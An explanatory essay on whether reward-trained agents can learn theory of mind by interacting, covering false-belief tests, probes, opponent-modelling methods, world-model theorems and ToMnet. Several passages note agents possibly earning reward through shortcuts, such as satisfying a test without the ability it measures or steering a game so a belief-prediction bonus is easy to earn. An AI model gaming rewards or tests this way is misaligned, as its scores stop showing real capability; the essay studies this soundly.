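# Can agents teach themselves theory of mind by training with one another?

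## What would it mean for an agent to teach itself theory of mind?

Theory of mind is the ability to represent the mental states of others (what they perceive, want and believe) and to use those representations to predict or influence what they do. The term comes from research on apes. In *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, Premack and Woodruff (1978) said that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because inferences about them yield predictions about behaviour. Psychologists soon applied the idea to children, and computer scientists later applied it to machines.

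Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from human writing, which is full of people who want things, doubt each other and hold false beliefs. Other artificial agents learn only from reward, in simulated worlds they share with other agents, without any text that describes minds. If such an agent came to represent what the others believe, it would have learned to do so by interacting with them.

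### From a chimpanzee to the Sally-Anne test

Premack and Woodruff showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, short videotapes of a human actor struggling to get at bananas. After each tape they offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials and made all three errors on the problem in which the actor had to take cement blocks off a box.

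Premack and Woodruff set out two simpler explanations than mind-reading for Sarah's choices. She might have recognised a familiar sequence of events and picked the photograph that completed it. Or she might have put herself in the actor's place and picked what she would have done, which requires her to understand the actor's purpose but not what the actor knows. They proposed instead that she inferred both that the actor wanted the bananas and that the actor knew how to reach them, but they conceded that this first experiment could not show which explanation was right.

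Several commentators on the paper, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, saw that a better test would need to involve a false belief. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) illustrates the argument with a piece of chocolate. Suppose A knows that the chocolate is in the basket and watches B search for food. A can expect B to look in the basket because the chocolate is there, without considering what B thinks. A prediction based on B's belief differs from one based on the chocolate's actual location only when B is wrong about where it is.

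Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned this into an experiment in 1983. Children watched a character put an object in one place and leave, then saw the object end up somewhere else. They had to point to where the character would look on returning. The abstract, reprinted in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, gives the share of children who answered correctly in both of two stories: none of the 3–4-year-olds, 57% of the 4–6-year-olds and 86% of the 6–9-year-olds. *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) used a simplified version that became standard. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out, and Anne moves it to her box. The correct prediction is that Sally will look in the basket when she comes back. As Leslie (2000) explained, making this prediction means taking into account both her desire for the marble and her belief about where it is. A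 false-belief test is any test in which the world changes without an agent seeing it, and the subject must predict that the agent will act on its outdated belief.

Artificial agents usually take the test in a gridworld, a rectangular board on which an agent moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) lists several gridworld versions of the Sally-Anne story, most of which shift or swap the positions of objects. For example, a learner and a partner might share a five-by-five board with food in the west corner. The partner looks at the food and then turns away. While the partner is turned away, the food moves to the east corner in view of the learner. When the partner turns back and sets off, a learner with theory of mind should expect the partner to go west, where it last saw the food.

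The learner has no language, so experimenters have to infer from its actions where it expects the partner to go, for instance by rewarding it for reaching the partner's destination first. They also need a control episode that is identical except that the partner sees the food jump. In that episode the learner should expect the partner to go east, and a learner that had only learned to choose the old location would fail.

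### Why the belief has to be able to differ

The grid makes it possible to say exactly what belief tracking is. Write *w* for the food's location as the learner knows it, and *b* for the location where the partner takes it to be. The value of *w* changes whenever the food moves. The value of *b* follows a different rule:

- if the partner can see the food at this step, *b* takes the value of *w*;
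- if it cannot, *b* keeps its old value.

(A partner that reaches the west corner and finds it empty will have to revise *b* too, but the prediction comes before that.) Belief tracking means recording *b* separately from *w*. As long as the partner watches everything, *b* and *w* are equal, and a learner that stores only *w* predicts the partner perfectly. Success in those episodes therefore can't show whether a learner tracks beliefs. This is Dennett's point, and it is why only a belief that can differ from the agent's own knowledge counts.

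Even then, a simple rule may pass the test. In experiments by William Fabricius and colleagues, children heard about Maxi, who leaves his chocolate in a blue box before his mother moves it to a green one. The experimenters added a red box that had no part in the story. Neuroscience News' *Children Do Not Understand Concept of Others Having False Beliefs* reports that young children then answered blue half the time and red half the time. They seem to have worked out that Maxi would get it wrong, which is enough to find the right answer when there is only one wrong place to look. A gridworld with only two candidate corners has the same flaw. A learner with the rule "a partner that missed the move goes to the wrong cell" passes there but drops to guessing once there is a third candidate.

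The test can also be too hard. Bloom and German point out that a child has to follow two characters, remember two locations and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look rather than where she should. Three-year-olds fail a similar task about an outdated photograph, which involves no beliefs. Yet two-year-olds name a toy and gesture towards its place more often if their parent was absent when it was put on the shelf. On their view, passing a false-belief test is therefore informative, but failing it need not show that a child lacks theory of mind.

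Passing a test is less convincing evidence of theory of mind in an artificial agent than in a child. Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) observe in *Mind the gap* that nobody thinks children acquire theory of mind by taking the Sally-Anne test over and over. An artificial agent, however, may well have been trained entirely on the situation used to test it.

### How agents learn from reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the agent to make behaviour that earns reward more likely. The agent isn't told which action was correct, and the reward may come many steps after the action that earned it. The rule it learns for choosing an action in each situation is called its policy.

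Under partial observability, an agent sees only part of the state of the world. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) gives the example of a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners, where the agent can observe its own position and energy level but not whether either source currently holds food. Another agent's goals and beliefs are also unobservable, with the added difficulty that they never come into view.

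An agent that cannot see everything needs a memory. A recurrent network stores its memory in a hidden state, a list of numbers that it recomputes at every step from the previous list and the latest observation. An artificial partner can be said to hold a false belief when, for example, food moves outside its field of view and it keeps acting as before because its hidden state contains nothing about the move. Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues used the same behavior as a sign of false belief in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), where a network learned to predict agents by watching them.

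In multi-agent reinforcement learning, each agent's environment includes the other agents, which may have fixed policies or may be learning too. If they are learning, the environment keeps changing, and a policy that earned high reward earlier in training may stop doing so.

In self-play, an agent trains against or alongside copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. This method produced very strong chess and Go programs. *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2025) cites these programs as a warning, because some people had argued that both games depend heavily on reasoning about the opponent's mind, but the programs succeeded with search and accumulated experience instead.

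In open-ended training, agents face a changing stream of tasks and co-players with no fixed end point, instead of a single game. Aru and colleagues recommend studying the example of XLand, a large simulated world whose tasks range from fully cooperative to fully competitive. They say it is unknown whether agents there learn theory of mind as one of their strategies.

### What there is to represent about another agent

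"Modelling the other agent" can mean very different things. On the grid, a learner might represent any of these:

- **Skill.** How reliably the partner gets to food it is heading for.
- **Goal.** Which food it wants, if there are several kinds.
- **What it sees.** Whether the food is inside its field of view right now.
- **What it believes.** Where it takes the food to be, rightly or wrongly.
- **What it believes about the learner.** Whether, for example, it thinks the learner missed the food's jump.

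A partner's skill, goal and strategy are part of what researchers call its type, the unobserved traits that determine how it behaves. A learner can estimate these traits from the partner's past behaviour. Inferring them in order to respond is called opponent modelling, a term that covers partners as well as rivals. What the partner sees depends on where it stands, which way it faces and what blocks its view. Its beliefs are harder to infer because they also depend on what it saw earlier. Two partners in the same cell, facing the same way and wanting the same food, may walk in opposite directions if only one of them saw the food jump to a new place.

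A belief about the world, such as "the food is in the west corner", is a first-order belief. A belief about another agent's belief is a second-order belief. Here, the order refers to the belief that the subject must attribute to another agent, so the Sally-Anne test concerns a first-order belief and the last item on the list concerns a second-order one. Beliefs can be nested further, though Premack and Woodruff thought that about four steps are enough to make humans uncomfortable.

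Children tend to acquire these abilities in an order that Aru and colleagues summarise. They first understand that people want different things, then that people believe different things, then that someone without access to a fact will not know it, then that people can hold false beliefs, and then that people can hide what they feel or think. Aru and colleagues do not insist that machines must follow the same order, but they expect desires to be relatively easy to learn because desires show in behaviour. It would therefore not be very surprising if reward-trained agents learned to recognise each other's goals, and evidence that they had would not show whether they also understood each other's beliefs.

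### Three grades of evidence

The weakest grade requires only that the learner act as an agent with theory of mind would. But different causes can produce the same action. In an example from van der Meulen and colleagues, someone opens a door for a colleague, and an onlooker can't tell whether they considered what the colleague wants or acted out of habit. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk raised the same objection about apes in *Chimpanzee minds*. They argued that a chimpanzee that has seen threat displays can learn that charging tends to follow, and adjust, by forming categories of behaviour. It may or may not also think of the other animal as angry.

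Training on reward makes this worry more pressing, because nothing in the training favours theory of mind over a simpler rule that earns the same reward. Such a rule is a shortcut, a way to earn the reward or pass the test without the ability that the test was meant to measure. Aqeel Labash and colleagues, in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019), rewarded an agent for taking food that a dominant agent could not see and penalised it for taking food in plain view. Aru and colleagues later noted that a rule about the dominant agent's position and orientation relative to the food would earn the same reward, without any representation of what that agent sees. They did not show that the agent used this rule, only that the score could not exclude it. Human tests have the same weakness. François Quesque and Yves Rossetti reviewed the classic ones in *What Do Theory-of-Mind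 Tasks Actually Measure?* and concluded that most do not require anyone to represent another's mental state.

Stronger evidence comes from a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity. For the grid, they would record the learner's hidden state *h* over many episodes, label each one with the corner where the partner believes the food is, and fit weights *v* and a constant *c* so that *v·h + c* is positive for west and negative for east. If the probe works on fresh episodes, the hidden state carries the information. But when the partner has seen everything, its belief *b* matches the food's true location *w*, so a probe for *b* can succeed by reading *w*. The probe must therefore also work on episodes where the two differ. Even then, success shows that the information is present, not that the network uses it. If a learner remembers the whole scene,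 its hidden state might contain enough for a probe to recover the partner's belief, even if the policy ignored that belief.

The strongest grade of evidence comes from causal intervention, in which researchers change the agent's internal activity and check whether its behaviour changes as predicted. They can ablate, or delete, the part that seems to carry the belief. If the agent performs as well as before, it was probably using a shortcut or did not need that part. They can also push the activity along the direction that the probe found. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) does this in models that process both images and text, using gridworld stories about true and false beliefs. It selects the components most sensitive to the difference between the two and shifts their activity by an adjustable amount. For the learner on the grid, a push from "the partner believes west" to "the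 partner believes east" should make it act as though the partner were about to go east, without changing its own record of where the food is. If the push only makes the learner perform worse in general, that is poor evidence that the direction represents the partner's belief.

### Why leave language out?

Frontier language models match human performance on many of these tests, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which also describes experiments that used probes and interventions to identify a story character's belief inside smaller models. The scores are sometimes fragile. *Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence* (Gurney, Pynadath and Ustun, 2024) mentions a model that passed 75% of 40 false-belief tests but had trouble with trivially altered versions of them. A language model has also read countless accounts of people who were mistaken about where something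 was, often with an explanation of why, and probably many copies of the Sally-Anne story itself. Even if its scores were robust, they could not show that theory of mind arises without such accounts.

An agent trained only on reward could show theory of mind. It would count as having taught itself only if nobody had labelled other agents' beliefs for it, built a belief-tracking component into its network, or given it human text to learn from. Its designers still choose the world, the reward and the other agents, so "taught itself" is a matter of degree. If they design a game that rewards only correct guesses about beliefs, they come close to teaching the agent theory of mind themselves.

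There are reasons to expect that agents cannot teach themselves theory of mind. Deaf children whose parents have not mastered sign language develop it much later than other children, and Aru and colleagues wrote in 2022 that there was no evidence of an understanding of false belief developing without language input. Great apes have passed a false-belief test that measures where they look, though researchers dispute what that result means. Aru and colleagues also suspect that human brains have innate biases, such as a newborn's preference for faces, that help children learn about minds and that ordinary neural networks lack. If an agent without language were shown to act on a record of another agent's false belief, that would be strong evidence that language is not necessary. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the cause could be the lack of language, the lack of those biases, or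 an environment in which other agents' beliefs made no difference to the agent's reward.

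## When does it pay an agent to model the others?

Training on reward teaches an agent about its partners only when knowing about them increases its reward. The size of that increase depends on the game, and calculating it takes only arithmetic if the game is small enough.

Suppose the environment picks a partner at random at the start of every episode, and a partner of type *z* comes up with probability *p(z)*. Let *V(π, z)* be the total reward the agent can expect from following policy *π* with a partner of type *z*. The agent never observes *z*, so training favours the policy with the highest average over types, Σ *p(z) V(π, z)*.

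An agent that ignores everything its partner does must use the single policy with the best average reward. An agent that learns the partner's type *z* from an oracle at the start can use the best policy for that type. The difference between their rewards is the most an agent can gain from knowing its partner's type. An agent with a memory can gain part of that difference without an oracle, because the partner's behaviour is evidence of its type. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a type after some history is proportional to *p(z)* times the probability that this type would have behaved as the partner did.

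In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and the matcher wins if the sides agree. Suppose the opponent is one of two equally common types, one that shows heads 80% of the time and one that shows heads 20% of the time. Across both types, heads come up half the time, so a matcher with no memory wins 50% of rounds whatever it plays.

Suppose the matcher has seen heads, heads, tails. The first type produces that sequence with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and the second with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. The probability that the opponent is the first type is therefore 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.032) = 0.8. The next coin will be heads with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so a matcher that plays heads wins 68% of the time instead of 50%. Averaged over all possible three-round sequences, the matcher wins the fourth round about 74% of the time. With more rounds,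 its win rate approaches 80%, the rate for a matcher that knew the type from the start.

So the agent has an incentive to model its opponent, but a very simple model is enough to earn the reward. Each head multiplies the odds that the opponent is the first type by four and each tail divides them by four, so only the difference between the two counts matters. A network that stores this difference in its hidden state and plays the side it has seen more often wins as many rounds as a perfect Bayesian, without representing what the opponent wants or believes.

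### Where the pressure disappears

If the opponent shows heads exactly half the time, no policy wins more than 50% of rounds, so a record of its past play doesn't help. The matcher can also flip a fair coin. This is its equilibrium policy, which no opponent can exploit and which it can play without knowing who the opponent is. In richer games, an equilibrium policy may even bluff. But the coin flip also wins only 50% against the two biased types. In *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Moreno, Hughes and colleagues (2021) warn that agents in competitive games may learn an unexploitable strategy of this kind when they could do better by adapting to their opponents' weaknesses.

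A single partner with fixed behaviour leaves no type to infer. He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the formal reason. Suppose the partner takes action *o* in state *s* with a fixed probability *q(o | s)*, and *T*ᴹ gives the probability of the next state *s′* once both agents have acted. From the learner's side, taking action *a* in state *s* then leads to *s′* with probability

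*T(s, a, s′)* = Σₒ *q(o | s) T*ᴹ*(s, a, o, s′)*.

The agent can treat the partner as part of its environment, so ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning is enough. A matcher that only meets the first type learns to play heads and needs no memory.

This reduction assumes that the partner's choice depends only on a state the learner can see. The partner in the gridworld false-belief test breaks that assumption, because where it walks depends on what it saw earlier. Moreno and colleagues argue more generally that, even if the other agents keep to fixed policies, the unknown part of the world includes what those agents know, so a learner has reason to form beliefs about their beliefs. A learner with a single fixed partner therefore has no need to infer the partner's type, but it still has some reason to track the partner's beliefs if they change during the episode and affect what the partner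 does.

Types can also differ without changing the best response. If one opponent shows heads 80% of the time and the other 60%, the matcher should play heads against both. Telling them apart would help it predict its score but not win more rounds. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study hidden conditions of the environment, which they call domains. They call two domains control-equivalent if the same actions are near-optimal in both, in every state and for every goal. Partner types can be control-equivalent in the same sense, and reward then gives an agent no reason to distinguish them.

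The agent also has to get the evidence early enough to use it. If every episode of matching pennies lasted one round, the matcher would win 50% of the time, however good its memory was.

### What competence forces an agent to know

So modelling can pay. It would be a stronger claim that any sufficiently competent agent *must* have a model, however its designers trained it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a claim of this kind about environments. Their theorem has the following conditions:

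- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change.
- The agent sees the whole state and receives a goal as input. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence.
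- For every goal of depth up to *n*, where *n* is greater than 1, the agent succeeds with at least (1 − *δ*) times the probability of the best possible agent.

Under these conditions, the agent's policy alone determines an estimate of every transition probability *P*, with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

For *P* = 0.8, *δ* = 0.1 and *n* = 101, the bound is about 0.06. It shrinks as the agent handles deeper goals or fails less often.

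The proof recovers the estimate from the agent's first action when it is given either-or goals. In matching pennies, the goal could be that the opponent shows either at most *k* heads in 100 rounds or more than *k*, with the agent's first action committing it to one of the two. If the opponent shows heads 80% of the time, a competent agent picks "more than *k*" when *k* is 60 and "at most *k*" when *k* is 95. The value of *k* at which the agent switches indicates the opponent's rate of heads.

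That example also shows how the theorem applies to other agents. In the formula of He and colleagues, a fixed partner's behaviour is part of the transition probabilities, so a general agent that shares a world with such a partner must carry information about that behaviour. But the theorem's conditions exclude many interesting partners. A partner that is still learning changes the transition probabilities, and a partner with a hidden type means that the agent no longer sees the whole state. The theorem also doesn't apply to short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover anything about the transition probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach immediately after its first action.

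The result seems to hold even for imperfect agents. In an experiment with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, every trained agent failed some goals completely, so the theorem's error bound was useless. A simplified version of the extraction procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

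The goals that Richens and colleagues consider describe simple navigation by a single agent. Since world models support abilities such as social cognition, they suggest that their theorem could explain away theories on which social complexity drove the evolution of these abilities. As an argument about theory of mind, this skips a step, because a model of a world without other agents contains nothing about them. The theorem may explain why an agent would have machinery for learning how things behave, but the agent will learn about others only if they are part of its world and their behaviour affects whether it achieves its goals.

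Two papers from 2026 relax the conditions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, allows the agent to act at random and to see only part of the state, as long as *δ* is below one half. This version seems to cover hidden types and hidden beliefs. The agent has to know how likely each transition is but never has to work out which state it is in, because the best strategy for the goals in the proof is to move at random, and only the first decision takes any knowledge. For a partner's mind, that would mean knowing how beliefs change in general but not what this partner believes now. The theorem also depends on goals that refer to the true state, so an agent can reach one without noticing. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need to know the underlying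 world at all.

Yamin and colleagues study memory directly, in a set-up close to that of partner types. The environment picks a domain at the start of each episode, and the agent has to infer it from experience. Suppose the same visible state occurs in two domains, but the good actions there in one domain are bad in the other. An agent that is near-optimal in both must then reach that state with different memory contents in each. Yamin and colleagues measure the difference by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. This distance must be at least 1 − *η*₁ − *η*₂, where each *η* equals *ε* / (*ρ γᵗ g*). Here *ε* is the reward the agent loses compared with the best policy, *ρ* is the probability that it reaches the state, *γᵗ* is the discount on rewards *t* steps ahead, and *g* is the reward lost by choosing wrongly there.

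In matching pennies, let *F*₁ be the probability that the matcher plays heads in a given round against the first type of opponent, and *F*₂ the probability against the second. The matcher's average chance of winning that round is 0.5 + 0.3(*F*₁ − *F*₂). To win more than half the time, it has to play heads more often against the first type, and only its memory of earlier rounds can produce that difference. A win rate of 68% requires a difference of 0.6.

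The theorem does not quite cover this game. Yamin and colleagues compare the agent with the best policy for each domain, which in effect knows the domain from the start. A matcher has to guess in the first round, and against at least one of the two types it loses 0.3 of a win or more by guessing, which is too much for the theorem to apply. The one-line version avoids this problem because it only counts rounds won.

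Yamin and colleagues also ran an experiment in a gridworld where a corridor ends in a fork. The agent can see whether its goal lies up or down, but in one of the two domains the up and down controls are swapped. An agent without memory reached the goal in 19% of episodes, worse than the 50% it would have got by committing to either arm. Two recurrent agents reached it in 75% and 78% of episodes, and an agent that could see a short window of recent steps reached it in 88%. Linear probes could not tell the domains apart when an agent first arrived at the fork, because it had no evidence yet of which domain it was in. After the agent had tried one arm and come back, the probes identified the domain 97% to 100% of the time for the agents with memory and 50% of the time for the one without. A recurrent network that received the domain as an input also scored only 78%, so the recurrent agents'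 remaining failures may be due more to the difficulty of training than to not knowing the domain.

### From behaviour to beliefs

The learner that earns a reward for reaching its partner's destination first should go east if the partner saw the food jump from west to east, and west if the partner didn't. The board looks the same in both cases, so by the argument about memory, a learner that reliably wins must remember something that distinguishes the two histories. Reward can therefore force an agent to keep information that its partner's belief depends on.

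It can't force the agent to store that information as a representation of the partner's belief. The rule "if the food moved while the partner faced away, go to the old place" also separates the two histories, and it is the sort of behavioural rule that Povinelli and Vonk proposed for chimpanzees. As the number of hiding places and moves grows, the list of such rules gets longer, and a single record of where the partner thinks the food is becomes more compact. No theorem guarantees that training finds the more compact solution. The two solutions would behave differently in situations outside training. For example, if a partner learned the food's location in some new way, a general record of its belief would still give the right prediction, but a list of old cases would not.

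Richens and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their own result. They prove that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan, and they leave open what the agent can be said to know. On the grades of evidence for theory of mind, these theorems guarantee at most that a suitable probe will find an encoded model.

### What built-in opponent models earned

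Between 2016 and 2023, several groups gave agents an explicit model of the other agents and compared them with agents that had none. These designs are now mostly of historical interest, but the comparisons show roughly how much modelling others helps.

DRON, the agent built by He and colleagues, extends a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future reward of each possible action. It adds a second network that receives a summary of the opponent's behaviour, such as how often it has made each kind of move and how often it has won the ball. One version of DRON joins the outputs of the two networks. In the other, several "expert" networks each estimate the rewards, and the opponent network determines how much each estimate counts. In its basic form, DRON learns only from the error in its reward estimates, though He and colleagues also tried training it to predict the opponent's action or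 strategy as well.

He and colleagues tested DRON in a soccer game on a six-by-nine grid, against a scripted opponent that chose at random before each game whether to attack or defend. Late in training, the plain DQN averaged a reward of 0.616, compared with 0.660 for the joined version and 0.675 for the mixture of experts. The extra prediction tasks helped the joined version a little but didn't help the mixture. They also tested the agents against each strategy separately. The last column is the plain average of the two scores.

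| Agent | Against attack | Against defence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN trained only against attack | 0.897 | 0.480 | 0.69 |
| DQN trained only against defence | −0.272 | 0.504 | 0.12 |
| DQN trained against both | 0.811 | 0.498 | 0.65 |
| DRON, joined | 0.875 | 0.493 | 0.68 |
| DRON, mixture of experts | 0.870 | 0.486 | 0.68 |

Knowing the opponent's strategy raises the average score by only about 0.01 in this game. An agent that knew the strategy in advance would average about 0.70, and the specialist trained only against attack averages 0.69 while ignoring the strategy. He and colleagues read these scores as a success for opponent modelling, since DRON comes close to the specialists against both strategies. But most of DRON's advantage over the DQN trained against both must come from something else, probably because the network learns more easily when it does not have to treat two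 different opponents as one.

The partner's goal matters much more in the coin game from *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018). Two agents move around an eight-by-eight grid with four coins in each of three colours. Each agent has a private goal colour, and they can't communicate. Their shared reward adds the squares of their combined coin counts in the two goal colours and subtracts the square of their count in the third. If they collect all eight coins in the goal colours, they earn 16 + 16 = 32. If they instead collect three in each goal colour and two in the third, they earn only 9 + 9 − 4 = 14.

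Their method, Self Other-Modeling (SOM), uses one network with three inputs: the state, the agent's own goal and a guess at the other agent's goal. To choose an action, the agent runs the network from its own position. To improve the guess, it runs the same network from the other agent's position, with the two goals swapped. It then adjusts the guess, ten times per step in most experiments, to make the action the other agent just took more probable. In effect, the agent looks for the goal that would have led it to act the same way. Training uses no labels for the other agent's goal and updates the network's weights only from the agent's own reward at the end of the episode.

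SOM clearly outscored three baselines in the coin game over five training runs. One baseline had no model of the partner, and the other two, one of them adapted from DRON, learned to predict its actions. Predicting actions was not enough to match SOM, so explicitly estimating the partner's goal seems to have helped. Raileanu and colleagues report that the estimated goals also improved policies in their other two games, one of them competitive. But SOM relies on the two agents being alike, because it uses its own policy to interpret the other's behaviour. Both agents also see the whole board, so SOM infers what the other wants but never has to deal with a false belief about where something is. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still cites SOM, alongside more recent work that infers an opponent's subgoals.

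LIAM, the method of *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), does not assume that the agent can see the full board. While the agent learns its policy, it also learns to model the other agent's trajectory from its own, so after training it needs only its local observations. LIAM significantly raised the agent's returns compared with baselines that had no such model. It works only if the other agent's actions affect what the learner observes. Otherwise the learner has no evidence about the other agent and represents an average over everything the other might be doing. The method also does not address the case where several agents learn at the same time, which is normal in multi-agent training.

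### Building in beliefs about beliefs

Moreno and colleagues built an agent that represents another agent's beliefs, rather than just its goals or trajectory. They number orders of belief from zero, so their "first-order belief" is a belief about another agent's belief, usually called a second-order belief. Their agents have one recurrent network for choosing actions and a second for representing beliefs, whose output also feeds into the policy. A "B0" agent trains the second network to predict hidden facts about the game, while a "B1" agent trains it to predict what another agent believes about those facts. The B1 agent works out what the other would believe by running its own belief network on the other's past observations, which it receives in hindsight during training. Moreno and colleagues compare this to card players looking at each other's hands after a game.

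A belief includes how likely each possibility seems, not just a single guess, and one of their test games shows why that matters. One player faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. It can open a door or wait and listen, and each time it listens there is a 50% chance that a growl reveals where the tiger is. A second player hears whether there was a growl but not where it came from, and has to guess whether the first player will open a door or keep listening. The first player is certain where the tiger is after a growl, but considers both doors equally likely after silence.

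If the second player represents the first player's belief by one sampled guess, that guess is "left" half the time after either a growl or silence, so it doesn't show whether the first player is informed. With ten samples, the guesses always agree after a growl, but after silence all ten are "left" only about once in a thousand times. Agents that learned from ten samples solved the game, while agents that learned from one failed badly. To succeed, the second player must know whether the first is informed, but it doesn't have to recognise false beliefs, because the first player never holds one.

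Their main test was Running with Scissors, a version of rock-paper-scissors in which two players gather items on a grid of 15 by 23 cells and neither can see what the other holds. The hidden facts for the belief network were the numbers of rocks, papers and scissors each player had collected. Some opponents strongly preferred one item, so there were distinct types to discover. Both B0 and B1 agents clearly beat an agent of the same architecture that used both networks for reward alone. They also beat an agent that predicted its opponent's actions and observations, which did poorly. That agent's poor performance seems at odds with LIAM's success, but the games differ, and Moreno and colleagues chose the hidden facts because they mattered for the task.

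When three B0 agents and three B1 agents trained together, the B1 agents earned more on average over eight runs, but this advantage disappeared if they learned from one sample at a time. This is fairly direct evidence that modelling beliefs can help an agent more than modelling facts alone, at least against opponents that track hidden facts. However, the agents did not discover how to model beliefs on their own, because their designers supplied both the hidden state and the other agents' histories as training targets.

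Another approach is to reward agents for something that requires them to model others. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), agents earned a bonus for influencing each other's actions. To estimate its influence, an agent had to predict how the others would have acted if it had done something else, so each agent had a model that learned from the others' observed actions. The bonus applied only when the other agent was in view, because the estimates were better then.

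In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) rewarded agents for predicting one another's beliefs rather than actions. One layer of each agent's policy network represents its beliefs and is trained on the true answers. A second component carries the other information the policy uses, and a training penalty keeps belief information out of it. Each agent predicts the other agents' belief layers, and its total reward is *r* = *r*_task + *λ r*_ToM, where *r*_ToM is the negative of its prediction error and *λ* sets the weight of that term.

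The test was a deception game with two landmarks, one of them the target. A team of agents tried to stay near the target without revealing it to an adversary, who could find it only by watching them. Without belief layers, the team's average score was 1.889 and the adversary's was −15.32. Giving both sides belief layers changed the scores little, to 2.209 and −15.17. When the team also earned the bonus for predicting others' beliefs, its score rose to 2.760 and the adversary's fell to −17.78. When the adversary earned the bonus instead, its score rose to −14.01 and the team's fell to 1.636.

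Whichever side had the bonus did better, but the results come from one simple game with five training runs per condition, and Oguntola and colleagues call them preliminary. An agent can earn the bonus by understanding the others better or by steering the game into situations where their beliefs are easy to predict, and Oguntola and colleagues intended both. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the gain came from understanding. The bonus also comes close to teaching theory of mind outright, as do the tests that reward only correct guesses about beliefs.

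Modelling beliefs does not always beat simpler training. In *Emergence of Theory of Mind Collaboration in Multiagent Systems*, Yuan, Fu and colleagues (2019) gave each agent a belief about its partner's private information and an estimate of what the partner believed about its own. The agent updated its belief by Bayes' rule, based on how likely the partner's last action would be under each possible private state. It learned to estimate the partner's belief from simplified versions that the partner revealed during training. This estimate let it prefer actions that told the partner something useful. Yuan and colleagues tested pairs of agents in a kitchen task and in a game of finding a free appointment. In the appointment game, their method could not outperform COMA, which trains agents together with a shared evaluator and gives them no explicit beliefs. They suspected that the beliefs in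 this game were too complex to learn precisely.

Reassigning agents to different groups changed the result. The belief-modelling agents then beat every rival method by a large margin, as the argument from partner types predicts. Two agents that always play together can settle on a private convention and never need to infer anything about each other, but an agent that meets a stranger has to infer what the stranger knows and wants from its behaviour.

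## Can a network learn that others hold false beliefs just by watching them?

A network can learn about other agents without playing against them, by predicting what they will do. The best-known attempt is ToMnet, which observes agents in a gridworld. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind gave it no built-in model of goals or beliefs and no label identifying the agent it was observing.

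### Three networks and a supply of strangers

ToMnet has three parts, which learn together:

- The character net reads records of an agent's past episodes. It turns each episode *τⱼ* into a list of numbers, known as an embedding, and adds these up: *e*_char = Σⱼ *f*(*τⱼ*).
- The mental state net reads what the agent has done so far in the current episode, along with *e*_char, and produces a second embedding, *e*_mental.
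- The prediction net combines both embeddings with the current state of the grid. It outputs probabilities for the agent's next action, the objects it will pick up and the cells it will visit.

Adding the embeddings accumulates evidence regardless of the order of the episodes, much like keeping a running difference between heads and tails in matching pennies. The sum suits fixed traits, such as which object an agent prefers, while the mental state net can track things that change within an episode, such as what the agent has already seen.

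In each training example, ToMnet receives a few past episodes of one agent and part of a new episode. Training adjusts all three parts so that the network assigns a higher probability to what the agent actually did, then repeats this with another agent. This is meta-learning, because the network learns how to learn about a new agent. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the embeddings differ from agent to agent. The weights therefore act as a prior that captures what the training agents have in common, and the embeddings act as a posterior for the specific agent being observed.

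The simplest experiment shows what the prior does. Each agent picks among five actions with fixed probabilities, which Rabinowitz and colleagues drew from a Dirichlet distribution, where a parameter *α* controls how uneven the probabilities tend to be. If an agent has taken an action *k* times in *N* observed moves, the best estimate of that action's probability is

(*α* + *k*) / (5*α* + *N*).

In a population with *α* = 0.01, most agents nearly always repeat one action, so seeing an agent step left once raises the ideal estimate of the probability that it will step left again from 0.20 to 0.96. With *α* = 3, the same step raises the estimate only to 0.25. ToMnet came close to these ideal estimates, and when it trained on a mixture of the two populations, it learned to expect both kinds of agent.

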